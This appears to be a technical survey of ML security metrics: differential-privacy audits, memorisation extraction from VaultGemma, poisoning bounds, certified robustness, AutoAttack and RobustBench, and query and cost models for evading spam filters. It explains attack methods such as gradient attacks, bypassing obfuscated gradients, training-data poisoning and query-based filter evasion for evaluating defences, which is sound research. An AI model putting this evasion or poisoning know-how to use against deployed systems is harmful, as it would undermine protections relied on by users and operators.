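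Benchmarks may not capture everything a model loses when it is trained with differential privacy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for the model to know. They then gave it the titles, had it write the articles and automatically checked its claims against the originals. For the AI topics, the originals supported 37.7% of claims after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before it saw any of these articles, so training with ε = 8 taught it nothing measurable about the AI topics.

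The difference between ordinary training and ε = 16 on these topics wasn't statistically significant, but human reviewers found a similar pattern. Among the articles with better automatic scores, they found support for 54% of claims from the ordinary model and 32% from the private one. The private models made false claims instead of just leaving out what they had failed to learn. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, didn't reflect the problem and was often better for the private models.

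### Auditing and its limits

To check a claimed ε, auditors can attack the training procedure themselves. They train many models, half of them with a chosen record and half without, and run an attack that guesses which is which. Let t be the share of models trained with the record for which the attack answers "included", and f the share of models trained without it for which it gives the same answer. By the definition, t can't exceed e^ε · f + δ, so

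ε ≥ ln((t − δ) / f).

If t is 60% and f is 5%, ε is at least ln 12, or about 2.5. If the auditors had run enough trials to rule out luck, a developer who had claimed ε = 2 would need to look for a bug. JAX-Privacy, the software library Google used for VaultGemma, includes tools for such audits, according to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

As with any security test, a failed attack doesn't give an upper bound on ε. If the attack outputs "included" equally often in both cases, the formula only shows that ε is at least zero. Even a perfect attack needs many trials to show that ε is large. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind, the true rate of false alarms could still be 0.3%, so with 95% confidence in each rate, the audit can only show that ε is at least about 5.8.

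Rare failures are even harder to find. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that no method can reliably estimate ε from outputs alone, because a system may violate the guarantee with negligible probability. For example, a program that publishes its entire dataset once in a trillion runs would pass any realistic audit.

The amount of memorisation found in VaultGemma depends on the choice of attack. Google took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google found no memorised passages, even when allowing small differences. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly in one attempt,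 and 9.8% when given five. Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9% in one attempt.

This doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which covers single sequences and counts each copy of a repeated sequence separately. By group privacy, ε is 10 for five copies of a sequence, so the model may be up to 22,000 times as likely to produce the text as it would be without them. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, which raises ε to 14 and the factor to 1.2 million. Widely copied passages may occur far more than seven times.

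### Bayes security

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues propose a rival metric modelled on cryptographic advantage. Their attacker wants to learn a secret, such as whether the data include a certain record. He knows how likely each possible secret is and exactly how the system turns secrets into outputs. He sees one output and makes the best possible guess. If R is his probability of error and G is what it would be without the output, Bayes security is

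β\* = the lowest value of R/G for any starting beliefs.

A value of 1 means that the output doesn't help the attacker, and 0 means that some pair of secrets is always distinguishable. The paper proves that the lowest value occurs when the attacker has narrowed the secret to the two that are easiest to tell apart and considers them equally likely. G is then 1/2, and β\* equals 1 minus the attacker's advantage, measured from 0 to 1. In the coin survey, the attacker errs a quarter of the time, so β\* is 1/2.

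An ε-differentially private system always has

β\* ≥ 2/(1 + e^ε),

and the survey meets this limit exactly. A high β\* says nothing about ε, however. A system that publishes each record with probability 1% has a β\* of 0.99 but doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε when δ is zero.

While ε depends on the worst output, β\* averages over all of them. In the repeated survey, a person's two answers match 10 times in 16, and the attacker can then be 90% sure. If the answers differ, he can only guess. On average he is right 75% of the time, the same as after a single round, so β\* is still 1/2 although ε has doubled.

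The case for β\* is that it measures how often an attacker will guess right and can justify using less noise. Suppose the survey question has a million possible answers and ε is 10. People then give their true answer only 2.2% of the time and otherwise pick another at random. An attacker who has narrowed a person's answer down to two possibilities will guess right about 51% of the time. The upper bound that ε gives for this success rate is 99.995%, which makes the survey seem to offer almost no privacy.

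Supporters of ε can reply that rare outcomes will happen to somebody in a large dataset. With a million respondents, about 22,000 give their true answers. If the attacker has narrowed one of those people's answers down to two possibilities, he can be almost certain which is true. A system that exposes 1% of its users can still have a β\* of 0.99, which is a serious weakness in a metric for large datasets. Differential privacy also doesn't require specifying what the attacker wants to learn.

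Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also claim that people can estimate β\* without access to the system's inner workings, by feeding in secrets and recording the outputs. The estimate approaches the true value as observations increase. This works because very rare failures barely affect an average.

Finding the most vulnerable pair of secrets may still take a lot of work, since 1,000 secrets form about 500,000 pairs. The paper offers a shortcut that compares each secret's outputs with a single reference distribution, but it only narrows β\* to a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. For a training procedure, each observation also requires training a new model. The method therefore seems more practical for systems that can be run many times with little computation, such as defences that stop eavesdroppers from using encrypted traffic to work out which websites someone is visiting.

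### A bound on poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much any one record, including one planted by an attacker, can change the probability of any outcome. By group privacy, k poisoned records can multiply that probability by at most e^(kε), again ignoring δ. For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is e, or about 2.7, so ten poisoned emails can raise the probability that a privately trained filter blocks a certain invoice from 1% to at most about 2.7%. The bound holds even if the attacker knows all the other training data and which invoice he wants to block, as long as he can't predict the noise.

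But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. Nelson's attack on SpamBayes used about a hundred emails, which at ε = 0.1 could make an outcome up to 22,000 times as likely. Keeping that factor at 2.7 would require an ε of 0.01. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, ten poisoned sequences could make an outcome up to 485 million times as likely, so a published privacy guarantee of this size does not help against poisoning. A filter that ignores its training data also gets a perfect score, like the server that always outputs zero.

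The randomised learner in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* is more likely to pick rules with fewer training errors, and it works the same way as a standard differentially private method. If each extra error multiplies a rule's weight by e^(−λ), replacing one training example changes the probability of picking any rule by a factor of at most e^(2λ).

### When equal values of ε are not comparable

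Differential privacy meets the buyer's demand for a guarantee better than any other metric so far. It applies to networks of any size and holds against attackers with unlimited computing power and any background knowledge. Unlike the guarantees for most ciphers, it doesn't require an unproven assumption that certain problems are hard to solve, although it needs correct code and good random numbers. It is also composable and quantifiable, as Szyller wants.

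People can compare ε across applications only if the unit of protection is the same, which limits the comparability that Cloudflare's introduction counts as a benefit. Suppose two spam filters both have ε = 1, but one protects each email and the other protects everything a user has written. For someone with 50 emails in the training data, the first filter guarantees only ε = 50 for all of them together, while the second guarantees ε = 1.

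Researchers use both kinds of unit, sometimes in the same paper. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) protects users in a collection of emails from the company Enron and single examples in a collection of mathematical web pages. Even "user" needs a careful definition. The Enron experiment left out received and forwarded emails because they can have several authors. *With Privacy, Size Matters* warns against using its results to rank three text-rewriting methods, because the methods work at different linguistic levels and so give different guarantees.

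A buyer comparing two products should therefore ask for δ and the unit as well as ε, and ask whether the definition compares datasets by removing a record or by replacing it. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same system can have twice the ε under the replacement definition.

A buyer deciding whether a guarantee is suitable has to compare the unit it protects with what people want to keep private. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They chose sequences as the unit because web text has no clear owners, and say that protecting whole users would be better where it is clear whose data is whose. The guarantee also covers only the training stage that used differential privacy. If a company uses differential privacy to fine-tune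 an ordinary model on its own documents, the guarantee does not cover the data from the model's original training.

A hospital would want to protect each patient's whole record, which takes more noise than protecting single notes. It should also expect the model to do worst on rare diseases, because Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the data.

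## Robust accuracy: bounds from proofs and from attacks

Differential privacy deals with changes to training data. The usual metric for evasion is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the worst change the attack budget allows.

This figure can rarely be computed for a large network. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. If the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, there are up to 17 options per value and up to 17^3072 possible photos, a number with 3,780 digits.

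Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy using both proofs and attacks. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a photo can alter the model's prediction. The share of photos that are correctly classified and have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share still correctly classified under every attack tried is an upper bound. If 430 of 1,000 photos are correctly classified and have certificates, and attacks fool the model on 300 others, its robust accuracy on these photos is between 43% and 70%, because nobody knows whether an allowed change could fool it on the remaining 270.

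The gap between the two bounds can be wide even for a tiny network. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network with a single hidden layer to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. They proved that an attacker who changes each pixel by at most a tenth of the brightness range can cause errors on no more than 35% of the test images. A standard attack caused errors on about 15%. The network's robust accuracy was therefore between 65% and about 85%.

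An exact solver can sometimes close the gap. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, studied another small MNIST network, for which an earlier proof had shown an error of at most 5.8% at the same attack budget. Their solver found either a successful attack or a certificate for every test image, which gave an exact error of 4.38%. The solver has to consider which of the network's units switch on or off, and the number of combinations can double with every extra unit, so the method doesn't work for large networks.

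### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works for large networks because it needs only their outputs. Like differential privacy, it uses noise to limit the effect of a small change, and an early version borrowed its proof from differential privacy. For each photo, it works as follows:

1. The program makes many copies of the photo and adds a random number to every colour value in each copy. The numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.
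2. The network classifies every copy.
3. The program outputs the class with the most votes. This voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, is what the certificate covers.
4. From the votes, the program calculates a lower limit on p₁, the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning class, and an upper limit on p₂, the probability for the runner-up.

*Position* (2025), a paper which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the radius within which no change can alter the result:

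R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because a normally distributed number is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. The radius is a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

With only two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, and the formula becomes

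R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly over a CIFAR-10 photo can alter each colour value by about 5 of the 255 steps. The same size of change is slightly more than enough to move a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between the two classes is flat. If the photo is at distance d from this boundary, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). When that probability is 0.99, d is 1.16, and an attacker can move the photo that far to put it on the boundary, where the vote splits evenly. A flat boundary is the worst case because, among all regions that contain 99% of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary loses copies fastest as the photo moves.

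In practice the program has to estimate p. Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner. At 99.9% confidence, p is then at least about 0.976, which reduces the radius to 0.99. With 100,000 copies and the same share of votes, the radius is 1.15. The number of copies also limits the radius the program can certify. If all 1,000 copies vote the same way, the program can conclude only that p is above 0.993. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then at most 1.23, or 1.91 with 100,000 unanimous votes. Even if a photo would withstand a change of 5, the program couldn't certify that with either number of copies.

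More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photo harder to recognise. The network also has to run thousands of times for one certified answer, which may be acceptable for a medical scan but not for a car's camera.

### Certified scores up to 2026

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reduced the harm from the noise by first cleaning each copy with an image generator trained to remove noise. It certified 71% of photos from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, against changes of up to 0.5. At the usual resolution, an ImageNet photo has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over them is a third of one brightness step each. In April 2026, Szyller still described certified radii as tiny for anything complex.

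*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains an estimator to pick a noise level for each input, instead of using one level for all inputs. An attacker could alter an input so that the estimator picks a different level, so the choice of noise needs its own guarantee. Training the estimator took 2.5 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and 63 hours on eight cards for ImageNet.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent figures, including a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method. The new method saves time by calculating the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. If the approximation overstates p, the radius is too large, so these figures are comparable with earlier ones only if the proof accounts for the approximation error, which is worth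 checking before treating 81.0% as a record.

The radius of 3.0 is also less impressive than it looks beside the Euclidean radii above, because it is an ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. A change spread evenly over all 3,072 values has an ℓ1 size √3072 times its Euclidean size, so a certificate for an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 covers all changes only up to a Euclidean size of 3/√3072, or about 0.05.

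*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) returns to the older kind of proof and combines it with adversarial training. The combination raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.7 percentage points, to about 43%, at a radius of 0.10. At 0.20, certified accuracy was zero. The drop probably reflects a limit of the proof, since attackers are unlikely to fool the model on every photo as soon as the radius doubles.

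The same paper warns that a degenerate model can score misleadingly well on certified accuracy. A classifier that labels every photo "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and no attacker can change its answer, so its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius. That is higher than the paper's own models score at a radius of 0.20. The paper therefore recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. Averaging the certified radius over all photos makes the problem worse, because the "cat" classifier then gets an infinite score.

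### A certificate against poisoning

Voting can also protect training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) divides the training data among many models and lets them vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to one model based only on the record's content, so adding a record can't affect where the others go. An attacker who plants k records can therefore change at most k votes.

Suppose 250 spam filters vote on an email, 160 for spam and 90 for legitimate. Each planted training email can change at most one vote from spam to legitimate, which narrows the lead by two. After 34 such changes the vote is 126 to 124 and the email is still classified as spam. A 35th would produce a tie, so the certificate for this email covers 34 planted emails. It covers only 17 replaced training emails, because replacing one can affect both the filter that loses the original and the filter that receives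 the substitute.

At least 226 of the 250 filters would have to agree for the vote to withstand the hundred or so emails in Nelson's attack on SpamBayes. Each filter would learn from only 40 of the 10,000 messages in his training set, and filters trained on so little mail are unlikely to agree that often. Using fewer filters would make each one more accurate, but it would also reduce the largest possible majority.

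The strength of this certificate depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. For the predictions it covers, the certificate is still easier to use than the poisoning bound from differential privacy, because it guarantees that the prediction will not change.

### Security evaluation curves

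A single robust accuracy figure measures accuracy at only one attack budget. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposed testing classifiers against attacks of increasing strength and plotting accuracy against attack strength, which gives a security evaluation curve. Strength could be the size of the change to each input for evasion, or the number of planted records for poisoning.

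These curves are mainly useful for comparing classifiers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) explains that the classifier that is more accurate without an attack may lose accuracy faster as attacks get stronger, so the curves of two classifiers can cross. It shows curves for the vision system of a humanoid robot that recognises 28 objects. One version of the system rejected images too far from its training data. This helped against small changes to the images but not larger ones, and it slightly increased errors when there was no attack. A buyer who saw results for only one attack budget could have concluded either that this defence helps or that it doesn't.

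Each point on a curve is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how close it is to the true value depends on the attack. Most attacks on images use the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each colour value. The fast gradient method takes one step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves back to the nearest allowed image whenever a step leaves the attack budget.

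The difference this makes is visible in a doctoral thesis from Umeå University. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, includes results for both attacks on the same undefended model and 100 MNIST images:

| Size of change | Errors under the one-step attack | Errors under the repeated attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 100% |

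A developer who tried only the one-step attack at 0.3 would have reported a robust accuracy of 40%, when the true figure for these images was zero.

Biggio and Roli also criticise the habit of looking for the smallest change that fools a model. That habit comes from early research on why deep networks are unstable, which wasn't meant as a security test. Real attackers have no reason to stop as soon as they cross the boundary. Within their budget, they should look for the input that the model misclassifies with the most confidence:

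maximise f_wrong(x′) − f_true(x′), with the distance from x to x′ at most d_max,

where f_true is the model's score for the correct class and f_wrong its highest score for any other class.

### Defences that didn't last

Testing with an unsuitable attack has long misled researchers. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. It worked on only 0.025% of malicious files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier. They had no rigorous explanation but suspected that the classifier's nonlinearity made it robust. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was suitable only for linear classifiers. Biggio and his colleagues then designed an attack that follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

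Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined the nine defences at a leading machine-learning conference that claimed, without proof, to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the nine made the gradient useless to an attacker, deliberately or by accident. Some, for example, rounded the input, so a tiny change to a colour value did not affect the output and the gradient was zero. Attacks that follow the gradient then failed, although the harmful inputs still existed.

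An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when he calculates the gradient. If a defence adds random noise, he can average the gradient over many runs. With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, under the threat models the defences' designers had chosen. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, did not rely on obscured gradients.

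Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but these tests were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from major conferences and broke them all, even though most of the original papers had reported results for adaptive attacks.

Athalye and colleagues examined all the defences of a certain kind at one conference, so seven failures out of nine is a fair estimate of how reliable such claims were in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences because they were instructive, so their result doesn't show that every defence of the time would have failed. But it does show that designers' evaluations of their own defences were weak evidence, even when they included adaptive attacks, because designers have little reason to keep looking for an attack that would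 undermine their paper.

This makes it risky to rank defences by published robust accuracy, even when the attack budget is the same. Suppose defence A scores 60% and defence B scores 50%. If A's designers tested it with a gradient attack that A's own rounding step disabled, while B's designers spent months on attacks built for B, then B is probably the better choice.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

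One response was to take the choice of attack away from the designers. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and maximise different measures of error. The third looks for the nearest point at which the prediction changes. The fourth tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients, so a defence can't stop it by obscuring the gradient.

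AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Together, the attacks can therefore fool a model on more images than any one of them does alone. If one attack fools the model on 30% of images, another on 25%, and both succeed on 15%, the two together reduce robust accuracy to 60%. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

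RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce and colleagues launched soon afterwards, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its best-known list is for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, so the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% on this test, three points above the previous best, with a model that classifies about 94% of images correctly when there is no attack.

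They also estimated that larger models and more data would raise the score only slowly, towards a limit of about 90%. In a small experiment, people classifying images that had fooled the model seemed to face about the same limit. Some of the altered images no longer matched their labels, so a model could score 100% at this budget only by classifying those images incorrectly.

Standard tests have made comparisons much fairer, because every listed model faces the same attacks. But a fixed set of attacks can't be fully adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen of their targets. A designer can also adjust a defence until AutoAttack fails, even if other attacks would still succeed. RobustBench partly deals with this by accepting better attacks from outsiders and lowering a model's score when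 one succeeds.

The ranking also excludes defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably, including models that use randomness when they make a prediction, which rules out randomised smoothing. As a result, the best certified scores and the best scores under attack usually belong to different models, and subtracting one from the other doesn't give the gap for either. Someone who wants to know what a particular model can withstand needs both bounds for that model at the same budget, and few papers report both.

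### Who changes every pixel by 3%?

All these figures assume an attacker who starts with someone else's image and may only change it slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that most defence papers justify this assumption by security but don't name a system whose attackers face such a limit. They ask what real attackers can do, and sort them by how free they are to choose an input:

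- Some have to make a change that nobody can notice, even next to the original.
- Some may change the input visibly as long as its content survives.
- Some may submit anything that looks like a genuine input.
- Some may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as a working virus.
- Some have no restrictions at all.

Gilmer and colleagues think small changes to an input would matter for security only when an attacker can't choose the starting point and people would notice any difference, and they struggle to find a convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must get past software that recognises the broadcast, but his viewers want him to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, so he has no reason to keep the change invisible. Someone who attacks a voice assistant through an advertisement needs audio that doesn't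 sound suspicious, but nobody in the room has an original to compare it with.

They object to only some work on evasion. They accept an older study of spam that limits the number of changes to a message, because it gives a realistic reason for the limit. They also accept research on small changes done for other purposes, such as understanding how networks generalise.

The usual reply is that small changes are a minimal test: a model that fails when each pixel changes by 3% is unlikely to withstand an attacker who can do that and much more. This argument holds for the boxing stream, because nearly every small change to a video preserves its content and is therefore already available to the pirate. A model's robust accuracy against him can't be higher than its robust accuracy against small changes, except in the few cases where a small change alters the content.

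The argument fails when the real attacker can't make the small changes. A virus writer who slightly alters a program's bytes in random places will usually break the program. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't control every pixel in the image from a car's camera. A model could fail the minimal test and still withstand these attackers.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. Szyller points out that a limit on the distance between images doesn't cover changes that preserve an image's meaning, such as rotations and colour shifts. If an attacker shifts a picture of thin black and white stripes one pixel to the side, every pixel may switch between black and white. That far exceeds a budget of 8/255, although the picture looks the same to a person. So testing a model under small changes can give a good reason to reject it for content moderation, but not to buy it.

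### Failure rates and survival times

Meyers argues more broadly that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform under real-world attack. His evidence is mainly a 2023 study with Löfstedt and Elmroth, which forms the first part of the thesis. They tested eight kinds of attack against eight kinds of defence on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with hundreds of combinations of settings, and ran each attack on 100 images.

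No defence improved accuracy against every attack, and every defence reportedly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Results also varied greatly with the settings, so a single score for an attack or a defence could mislead.

Meyers and his co-authors also argue that accuracy is too coarse for uses where mistakes can kill. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in 10 million inputs, testers would need to run about 30 million inputs without an error, and repeat the test after every software change. They propose counting failures per second instead. Safety standards already use such rates. For a system in continuous operation that could kill one person, the least strict level in their table allows one failure in a billion seconds. They put the models' failure rates under attack at roughly 0.1 to 100 per second, depending on the dataset.

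The failures are real, but the comparison with safety standards is weak, because those standards count failures in normal operation, while this rate counts the errors an attacker can produce per second of computing. The study acknowledges that faster hardware would increase the rate, since the same model would make its mistakes sooner. Slower hardware would likewise lower the rate and make the same model safer by this measure.

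The study also treats the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on real failures, but acknowledges that better attacks might exist, which would make the worst case higher. The tests, which all used benchmark images, support the claim that accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to accuracy under attack, but not a claim about real-world attacks, which the study didn't observe. The defences were mostly simple filters on a model's input or output, and did not include adversarial training, which the leading models on RobustBench rely on.

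In a second paper, from 2024, Meyers and colleagues propose an alternative that they call the training rate and survival heuristic, or TRASH score:

C = (training time per image) / (expected time until an attack succeeds).

If training takes 0.1 seconds per image and an attack succeeds after 0.01 seconds on average, C is 10. A score far above 1 means that a successful attack takes much less time per image than training, and the paper suggests rejecting such a model before putting more resources into it.

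They estimate the expected time with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to predict how long patients will live. They ran tens of thousands of experiments on ResNet, a common type of image network, with between 18 and 152 layers. Their best statistical models could usually tell which of two attacks would succeed sooner from the network's settings and the type of attack, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deeper networks withstood attacks slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to answer each query.

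The paper contradicts itself on the most important result. Its discussion states that every ResNet configuration met the minimum requirement for the score, but its conclusion states that all of them failed.

A more basic problem is that C also depends on training time. If a developer finds a way to train the same model in half the time, C falls by half, although the model is just as easy to attack. C may help a developer decide whether further training is worth the money, but someone comparing two finished models would do better to look at attack time alone. Attack time also depends on which attacks the researchers tried. They used six and stopped the iterative ones after ten steps.

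## The cost of an attack: queries, attempts and money

To measure robust accuracy, researchers fix an attack budget and count how often the attacker succeeds within it. Some researchers instead measure how much an attacker needs to succeed, in test emails, attempts or money. This measure is useful to buyers because no filter stops every attacker, but many attackers will give up if an attack costs more than it earns.

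### Near-optimal evasion

A spammer trying to get past a webmail provider's filter can open an account there, send it different versions of his message and see which ones arrive. Each test is called a query. In 2005 Lowd and Meek asked how many queries he needs to find a version that gets through and is nearly as good for him as the one he wanted to send. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, call this near-optimal evasion.

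The filter turns each message into D features, such as word counts. If t is the message the spammer would most like to send and x is an altered version, the alteration costs him

A(x) = Σ cᵢ · |xᵢ − tᵢ|, summed over all D features,

where cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Changing an ordinary word costs him little, but a message without the link to his shop is nearly worthless, so the link has a very high cᵢ. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through.

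Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 5 or more. The spammer's message scores 9, with 3 points from "free", 2 from "winner" and 4 from the link. Removing either word costs him 1, and removing the link costs him 50. Without "free" the message still scores 6, and without the link it scores 5, so the filter blocks both versions. Without the two words it scores 4 and gets through, so the MAC is 2.

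The MAC resembles the smallest change that fools an image classifier. Biggio and Roli consider that change a poor security test because attackers have no reason to stop at the decision boundary. The spammer does, since every further change makes his message less useful to him.

The second quantity is the number of queries the attacker needs to find a message that gets through the filter and costs at most (1 + ε) times the minimal adversarial cost (MAC). Nelson et al. assume that the attacker knows the type of filter but not its settings, and that he has one message that gets through and one that doesn't.

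Their main result covers convex-inducing classifiers, which divide all possible inputs into two sets, at least one of them convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers belong to this family, and so does the sphere-shaped detector in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. If the blocked set is convex, the number of queries is at most

L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) · 2D,

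where L is a small number that depends on ε and on how much the spammer knows about the MAC at the start, and ⌈√L⌉ is √L rounded up. Suppose he knows that the MAC is between 1 and 100 and wants to get within 10% of it. L is then 6, so 1,406 queries are enough for 100 features, and about 140,000 for 10,000 features.

If the set of permitted inputs is the convex one, as with the sphere, the best method in the paper needs on the order of D⁵ queries. Theorists call this efficient because it is polynomial in D, but for 100 features it is about 10 billion queries, which a mail provider would notice. A buyer therefore needs to know the actual number of queries as well as how it grows with D.

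The spammer can do all this without working out the filter's rule. For general convex sets, the number of queries needed to reconstruct the whole boundary grows exponentially with D, but the number needed to find one good message does not. A filter can therefore be very hard to copy and still easy to evade, so the number of queries needed to steal a model is a poor measure of how well it resists evasion. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Vorobeychik and Li later generalised Lowd and Meek's analysis to efficiently learnable classifiers.

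### What a large query count proves

The number of queries also depends on how the attacker measures cost. If he cares about the Euclidean distance between messages instead of the sum of the changes, and the blocked set is convex, then every method needs at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 100 features and ε = 0.1 this is about 10³⁷. The bound needs no unproven assumption and holds even for attackers with unlimited computing power, which is more than cryptographers can claim for most ciphers.

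In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues regard such lower bounds as "significant evidence of effective security". The evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the spammer needs 10³⁷ queries to get within 10% of the lowest cost. If he will accept slightly more than ten times the lowest cost, he can again manage with a modest number of queries, so the bound may only mean that his message ends up worse than it had to be. Second, "worst case" means the filter in the family that is hardest for the attacker, so the bound does not guarantee that the filter on the company's server is hard to evade.

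The query count also drops sharply if the attacker has more information. Someone with a copy of the filter can search it offline and needs no queries. If a linear filter with D features returns its score along with its decision, an attacker can recover the entire rule in D + 1 queries, or 101 queries for 100 features.

Other things make the attack harder in practice than the theory assumes. The spammer may not know which features the filter uses. Even if he knows a combination of feature values that would get through, he still has to write an email with those values, and such an email may not exist. The filter's answers may be noisy, and the provider may retrain it on his queries. But if some of those queries look like ordinary mail and the provider labels them all as spam, retraining poisons the filter much as Nelson poisoned SpamBayes, perhaps without the spammer intending it.

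### When an attack doesn't pay

To turn queries into a prediction about what attackers will do, we need prices. An attacker who only wants money will attack if

probability of success × gain > cost of the attack,

and a defence deters him if it reverses this inequality. The University of Innsbruck's *Measuring Return on Attack*, a research project, plans to estimate the costs of attacking software from the prices that people publicly offer for exploits, which are ready-made ways of breaking into a program. Defenders could then spend money on security until attacks stop being profitable.

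Suppose a spammer needs 2,000 test messages to get past a filter. The provider closes each account after 50 tests, so he needs 40 accounts, which cost $1 each. He also spends eight hours on the job and values his time at $20 an hour. The attack costs him $200 in total.

Suppose the filter protects a sports club with 5,000 members, and the attacker sells pills. If one recipient in 5,000 buys and he makes $30 on each sale, he can expect to earn $30 from an attack that costs $200, so the filter is good enough for the club. Now suppose the same filter protects a company's accounts office, and the attacker sends a fake invoice for $50,000. If the office pays such an invoice one time in a hundred, he can expect to earn $500, which is more than the attack costs, so the filter is inadequate.

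The company could ask the provider to close accounts after five tests instead of 50. The spammer would then need 400 accounts, and his costs would rise to $560, which is enough to deter him. But if the price of an account fell to 50 cents, his costs would drop to $360 and the attack would be profitable again, even though the filter was the same.

The club's security also depends on who else uses the filter. If 100 similar clubs share it, a message that gets past it at one club may get past it at all of them. The spammer still spends $200, but he can now expect to earn $3,000.

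So an economic metric describes a filter in a particular market. It is very good at showing suitability because it includes what the attacker stands to gain, which the other metrics leave out. It is weak as a guarantee because a price can change overnight and because, as the Innsbruck project acknowledges, some attackers don't care about profit. Someone who wants to embarrass the company may be willing to lose $200.

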